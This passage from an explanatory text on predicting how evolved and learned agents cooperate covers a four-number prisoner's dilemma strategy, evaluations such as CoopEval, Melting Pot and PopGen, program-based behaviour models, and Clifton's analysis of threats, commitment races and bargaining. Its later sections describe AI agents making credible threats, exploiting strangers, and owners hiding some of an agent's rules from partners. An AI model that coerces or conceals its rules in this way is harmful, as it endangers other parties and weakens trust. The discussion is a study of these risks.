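Gallego points out that these games are no longer true social dilemmas, because one program controls all the players and none of them can choose to defect. The rotation formula uses only a player's number and the time, so it cannot respond to a player who breaks the schedule. If one of the ten players ran different code and always gathered, it would miss its turn to clean in six of the twenty phases. Those phases would have two cleaners instead of three, and the other players would continue to take their turns.

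## How well can an evolved agent's cooperation be predicted?

Harper and colleagues trained a strategy with one round of memory for total score. It forgives about half of all defections and came tenth of 176 in their tournament without noise. Four probabilities fully describe its behavior after the opening move.

| Own last move | Partner's last move | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 |
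| Cooperate | Defect | 0.5217 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.121 |

Training produced these numbers in the usual game, where a lone defector gets 5 points and a lone cooperator gets none. Suppose the payoffs change so that a lone defector gets 2 points and a lone cooperator gets 1.5, while mutual cooperation still gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. Cooperating now earns more whatever the partner does (3 instead of 2, or 1.5 instead of 1). Two agents that understand the new rules and maximise their own points will cooperate immediately, even if both defected in the previous round.

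Two copies of the trained strategy will behave as before, because the strategy doesn't take the payoffs as input. After a round of mutual defection, both cooperate with probability 0.121² ≈ 0.0146, exactly one cooperates with probability 2 × 0.121 × 0.879 ≈ 0.2127, and both defect again with probability of about 0.7726. If only one cooperated, the one that defected will certainly defect again in the next round, so the pair can't move directly to mutual cooperation. It stays in the one-sided state with probability 0.5217 and returns to mutual defection with probability 0.4783.

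Let *x* be the average number of rounds the copies need to reach mutual cooperation from mutual defection, and *y* the number they need from the one-sided state. Then

y = 1 + 0.5217y + 0.4783x

x = 1 + 0.2127y + 0.7726x

The first equation gives *y* = *x* + 2.09. Substituting this into the second gives *x* ≈ 99, so *y* ≈ 101. Until both cooperate, each copy averages about 1.23 points a round instead of 3. A single accidental defection between two cooperating copies puts them in the one-sided state, from which they need about 101 rounds to recover. Without mistakes, two copies that start by cooperating never stop under either set of payoffs, and an observer can't tell them from maximizers in the new game.

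Anyone who has the four probabilities can calculate this delay in advance. Few evolved agents have such a short description, so predictions usually have to rely on training conditions, tests with unfamiliar partners, a model that fits past behaviour, or an examination of the agent's code or network.

### Reasoning from the training conditions

A developer who knows the payoffs, the training partners, the selection rule and how players were matched can often predict an agent's general character. Knowing what the agent's format can represent improves the prediction. In the example above, the strategy didn't receive the payoffs as an input, which is enough to predict that it won't adapt to new ones.

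Details are harder to forecast, such as whether one of Axelrod's evolved strings would open by defecting.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, provide a check on this kind of reasoning with language models. They told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. The models first played each game once, with nothing to support cooperation. The researchers then added one of these mechanisms:

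- *Repetition*: the same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
- *Reputation*: players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation*: players can let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- *Contracts*: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

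The researchers prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium among rational players under each mechanism, if repeated games are likely enough to continue. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which will happen. The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers used the replicator dynamics to let the better-scoring models spread.

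| Mechanism | Equal numbers of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection moved each population in the direction one would predict from its incentives. But before selection, mechanisms with the same theoretical guarantee produced between 23 and 80 per cent of the possible gain. Some of the models' reactions also went against their incentives. Under the reputation mechanism, they cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, although a shorter game gives them less reason to protect their record. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record.

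A single model's success was also hard to foresee. In a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B scored second best at the start and second worst once the population had adapted. The six models learned by gradient descent, and selection only changed how common each one was, so these results are better evidence about evolving populations than about agents produced by evolutionary training.

### Testing agents with strangers

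The most direct way to find out how an agent treats strangers is to test it with agents it has never met. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built over 80 such tests for games with two to sixteen players. Developers can train their agents in a game's environment for as long as they like. The test uses the same environment, but some of the players come from a *background population* that the researchers trained separately and the agents have never met. The agents can't learn during the test.

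The tests differ in their mix of tested agents and strangers. In *resident* mode, the tested agents outnumber the strangers, which shows whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders. In *visitor* mode, the tested agents are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' conventions. A third mode, *universalization*, fills every place with copies of one agent. The researchers compare this to the moral question of what would happen if everyone behaved the same way.

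An agent can do very well in one mode and badly in another. The evolved machines that recognise their copies by an opening sequence would pass a universalization test almost perfectly, but when visiting they would treat most other players as enemies. The choice of score matters just as much. Melting Pot mainly measures the tested agents' average score, leaving out the strangers. The winning lookup table would therefore score very well against the tolerant opponent it exploited. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how the strangers fare, as a sign of what the agents might do to people.

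They found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped less well with unfamiliar players than agents trained on their own rewards. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, but evolutionary training could have the same problem. Selection on a group's total score can produce cooperation within the group, as it did in the games of apples and waste, without preparing its members to play with outsiders.

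Agents can cooperate poorly with strangers even when all players want the same thing. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in a game where one player picks a row of a 50-by-50 table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell where they cross. With training populations of only two agents, every method scored well when agents played with their training partners and much worse when they played with agents from other runs. The paper's own method did much better with strangers when its training population was larger.

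Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, used a stricter test, in which the held-out partners were hand-written programs with distinct habits that no training method had access to. The table shows the average team score when each agent played with the partner that suited it worst, for three of the five training methods they compared. In the meeting game, two players must agree on one of four equally good landmarks. In the kitchen game, two cooks make soup together.

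| Training partners | Meeting | Foraging | Hunting | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written by a language model to behave differently | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| Agents from self-play, where agents practise with copies | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| Agents trained to have incompatible conventions | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |

An agent trained with self-play partners did almost as well as the best method in foraging, but scored nothing with its worst partner in the meeting and kitchen games. In the kitchen, it never put an onion in a pot with any of the held-out partners. Even the best method was unreliable there. It averaged 31.2 over five runs with a standard deviation of 44.6, so some runs must have scored far below the average. These experiments measure coordination, not willingness to cooperate, but they show that a score with familiar partners can be nearly useless for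 predicting a score with new ones.

The number of tests also limits what a developer can conclude. If an agent defects in 1 per cent of situations, 300 randomly chosen tests have about a 5 per cent chance of missing it (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This applies only to situations like the ones tested. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) still assumes that agents know the environment and only their companions are new, so passing its tests doesn't show what an agent will do when the payoffs change. The four-number strategy could cooperate in every test with well-behaved strangers and still get stuck for 99 rounds in the changed game.

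A tester can find such a problem sooner by pairing the agent with partners chosen to expose it, such as one that defects once and apologises, one that never retaliates, and a copy of the agent that makes occasional mistakes. The earlier test with changed payoffs can use the same partners.

### Fitting a program to past play

An observer who can't run tests may still have a record of what the agent has done. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a method for predicting behaviour from such records. A language model reads a short record and writes many small Python programs that could have produced it. ROTE then weights each program by how well it explains the record, favouring short programs, and combines the best ones into a prediction. To allow for mistakes, it assigns a program's predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining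 ε among the other actions.

Suppose an observer considers three programs equally likely for a player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma: tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation. Let ε be 0.05. Suppose the player and a partner both cooperate for twenty rounds, and then the partner defects once.

| What the player does | Tit for tat | Grim trigger | Unconditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
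| Cooperates for 20 rounds | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Defects after the partner's defection | 49% | 49% | 3% |
| Cooperates again after the partner cooperates | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Twenty peaceful rounds don't help an observer tell which of the three programs an agent is running, because all three are equally likely to produce them. Two moves after a defection are nearly enough to identify the program. A long record of cooperation is therefore weak evidence about how an agent handles conflict, unless the record includes some conflict.

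The researchers tested ROTE in a grid world where agents move coloured blocks, and in a simulated household. It predicted actions up to 50 per cent better than imitation by a neural network, direct guesses from a language model, and a method that infers the agent's goals and beliefs. It also predicted people's actions in the grid world about as accurately as other people did. The grid world suited ROTE in one respect, because its artificial behaviour came from ten hand-written finite state machines. But the household robots ran on language models, and ROTE still did better than the alternatives. Neither setting involved threats or a temptation to defect.

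In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs, to search for programs that predict a player's next move in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The system selected programs for how well they predicted moves and how easy their code was to understand.

The data came from games of 300 rounds against 15 simple computer opponents. A win earned 3 points, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The researchers took 129,087 choices by 411 people from an earlier study and collected 90,000 from each of four language models. AlphaEvolve searched for programs using half of the games, and the researchers kept the other half for evaluation.

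The accuracy measure was *normalized likelihood*, roughly the probability that a program gave to the move the player actually made. Random guessing scores one third. A readable program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, well above chance but still leaving a lot of uncertainty about any one move. For every player type, the best evolved program beat a standard model from behavioural game theory. The best programs matched a neural network at predicting people and GPT OSS 120B, and beat it at predicting Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

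The programs for those three models also predicted one another's players well, with likelihoods at most 0.017 below that of the best program for each model. Predictions were significantly worse when programs for people were applied to the models, or the reverse. An observer who relies on experience with people may therefore misjudge an artificial partner, even one that wins about as often as people do.

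All the readable programs keep a running estimate of how well each move has done, and forecast the opponent's next move. They differ mainly in how many numbers the forecast uses. The program for people uses three, to count how often the opponent has played each move. The Gemini programs use nine, to count how often the opponent plays each move after each of its own previous moves. The GPT-5.1 program looks one move further back and uses 27.

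But Wang and colleagues found many programs of different complexity that predicted almost equally well. They treat the programs as hypotheses and don't claim that a language model keeps such counts. Two programs that make the same predictions over 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors can make different ones in a negotiation.

Their test with new payoffs was mild. When they multiplied every payoff by ten, the program's likelihood for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.491 to 0.462. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which move is best, so an agent that only maximized its payoff would have played as before. The evaluation also normally fits a program's numerical settings to part of the new data before testing it on the rest. A harder test would change which moves are worth playing and require the prediction beforehand.

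### Reading the agent itself

An observer who can read a small agent's code can work out its behavior without statistics. They can calculate the 99-round delay exactly from the four probabilities, and use the 64-letter table to see which opponents its agent will exploit. Longer programs take more work, but an observer can still search them for the conditions under which they defect. Understanding a neural network takes experiments like those on planning in Sokoban, which required a great deal of work for a single game. No comparable study has shown how an evolved network decides whether to cooperate.

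Letting players read each other's code also changes the game they are playing. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz about players who submit programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, without needing an opening handshake. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to another program, even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

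However, the program would defect even against a copy of itself that behaves identically but has one renamed variable. Two evolved networks that behave alike but have different weights would also fail the comparison. An agent's code also may not determine what it does. Clifton gives the example of two robots that play by pressing buttons, where reading a robot's program helps only if that program controls the finger that presses the button.

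### Are rules easier to predict than preferences?

Predicting a rule-following agent doesn't require knowing what it believes or expects. The agent also ignores temptations outside its inputs. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator rose from 5 points to 500, a points maximizer might well defect, but the four-number strategy would still cooperate with a cooperator every time. This indifference to payoffs makes the strategy trustworthy when betrayal becomes profitable, though it also keeps two copies in pointless conflict for 99 rounds.

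Jha and colleagues, who built ROTE, argue that much everyday behaviour is like this. At a pedestrian crossing, how people use crossings is a better guide to what someone will do than where that person is going. Predicting from goals also takes more computation, because the observer has to work out what the agent would do to reach each possible goal.

An agent's utility function also doesn't fully predict whether it will cooperate. When the conditional cooperators met, both cooperated only a quarter of the time, even though they knew each other's preferences.

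An agent that follows rules can still be hard to predict, because its rules may not cover a new situation. Whatever it does then is as untested as the unused entries in the winning lookup table. Clifton suggests that agents trained by evolutionary methods may follow "a complex network of decision-making heuristics" that a utility function doesn't easily capture. To predict such an agent, an observer would have to know what each heuristic does and which one applies.

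Whether a rule-following agent or a utility maximizer is easier to predict in a new situation depends on what has changed. If the payoffs change but the situation looks the same to the agent, the rule-follower is easier to predict because it will do what it did before. The maximizer is easier to predict if only the description changes. As long as it understands the rules, it will act the same whether the moves are called "cooperate" and "defect" or "ship" and "withhold", while a rule that responds to particular words might stop working. Adding a third player changes both the payoffs and the description, and a rule for two players may then not specify a move.

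### Threats and commitments

Clifton's research agenda concerns future AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It reports no experiments with evolved agents, so what follows about them is inferred from its models.

In one of its examples, a threatener decides whether to threaten a target, and the target decides whether to give in. The threatener has committed to carrying out the threat if the target refuses. The target's payoff is listed first.

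| | Threatener makes the threat | Threatener doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the target gives in with probability *q*, the threatener's expected payoff from the threat is 5q − 2(1 − q). This is positive when *q* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. An agent with a fixed rule of refusing is therefore safe from a threatener that knows the rule and threatens only when it expects to gain. Against a threatener with a fixed rule of threatening whatever the target does, the same agent loses 10 points each time, while a maximizer would give in and lose 5.

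A maximizer's threat in a single meeting is not believable unless the maximizer has committed to carrying it out. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat would leave the maximizer worse off and could no longer change the target's decision. The target can foresee this and refuse. But if an agent follows a rule of punishing every refusal, even when doing so leaves it worse off, its threat is believable. Clifton compares such an agent to people who reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and suggests that agents trained among other agents might acquire similar heuristics.

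Grim trigger, which evolved in most of Kuan and Salecha's cooperative populations, is a rule of this kind. Clifton calls it intuitively extremely dangerous as a way to promote cooperation, and prefers training agents to use more forgiving punishments. An agent that can't be persuaded to stop punishing will keep doing so even when the punishment began with a misunderstanding.

Commitments can also conflict. In the game of *chicken*, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. In Clifton's version, a driver who goes on while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. In one equilibrium, each goes on 10 per cent of the time, so they crash in 1 per cent of meetings. Each would like to commit to driving on before the other does, and Clifton warns that AI systems could race to make such commitments first. Selection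 could favour a rule of committing immediately if most training partners gave way, but two agents with that rule would crash every time they met.

Clifton also discusses *surrogate goals*, an idea from Tobias Baumann for making threats less harmful. The target adopts an extra goal that it doesn't value, and responds to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats against things it does value. A calculating threatener will threaten the extra goal if it would lose slightly less by doing so. In Clifton's numbers, when the target refuses such a threat, the threatener loses 1.9 points instead of 2, and the target loses nothing it cares about, instead of 10 points.

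The scheme depends on the target treating both goals alike. A developer could, in principle, add a surrogate goal to an explicit utility function. But an agent that gives in to threats because of particular cues may not react to threats against something new, and a threatener who noticed this would go back to threatening the original goal. The threatener must also believe in the surrogate goal, which is difficult if the agent has no identifiable goals.

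### Bargaining

Two maximizers often have a reason to settle. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 10 points to each. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 2 points by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 6 − 2 = 4 points on average to the first country and 4 − 2 = 2 to the second. If they agree on these odds, they could instead let a simulated war with the same odds decide who gets the territory. That would be worth 6 points on average to the first and 4 to the second, so both would be better off. Clifton takes this example from the political scientist Robert Powell.

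The settlement works only if both sides can commit to it and agree on the odds. Rational parties may still fight if each has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it. An evolved agent may also fight because a simulated war has no effect on its behavior. A rule such as "fight when another player enters the territory" ignores offers, even those a maximizer would find attractive. If the agent does have a rule for offers, that rule may come from training games with quite different stakes.

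More sophisticated commitments can help agents that understand them. An agent can commit to fighting only if the other side rejects a particular split, instead of threatening to fight unless it gets everything. Clifton notes that this can still fail if the two sides disagree about what split is fair or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. Evolution in separate populations could produce such differences. If one population settled on equal shares and another on shares according to strength, members of each would bargain efficiently among themselves but could fail to reach agreement with members of the other.

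Clifton therefore asks whether behavioural game theory, which studies what players actually do, will predict such systems better than classical game theory, which assumes players are rational. The behavioural approach seems the better place to start for an agent that follows evolved rules. But its findings are about people, and the rock-paper-scissors programs show how poorly a model of people can fit an artificial player.

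### What a partner can credibly learn

A partner can learn from an agent's record how it acts in situations that have come up often. The agent can make that record more informative by keeping promises when it would gain from breaking them. A promise alone is weaker evidence, especially from an evolved agent, because its training may not connect what it announces with the rule that chooses its moves. Clifton adds that artificial agents lack the signals people evolved, such as visible anger, to show that they mean what they say.

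Code is stronger evidence if the partner can read it and confirm that it is what runs. In the changed game, a partner that knew the four probabilities could use them to end the conflict. After mutual defection, it should try cooperating for one round, which succeeds with a probability of 12.1 per cent. If that fails, the strategy defects for as long as its partner cooperates, so the partner should defect once, which leads back to mutual defection, and then try cooperating again. Alternating in this way until an attempt succeeds takes about 16 rounds on average, compared with 99 for a copy that only follows the rule.

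The same knowledge can help an opponent. In Clifton's example, anyone who knows that an agent gives in to more than 29 per cent of threats has reason to threaten it. An agent that always refuses to give in is better off if others know its rule. An agent's owner may therefore want to reveal some of its rules and hide others, and a partner should take into account that the owner chose which ones to reveal.

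A record and a copy of the code each describe only one version of the agent. If its developer resumes training or installs a successor, the old evidence may no longer apply. A partner that relies on a long agreement therefore also needs to know who can change the agent before the agreement ends, and whether the partner would find out about a change.
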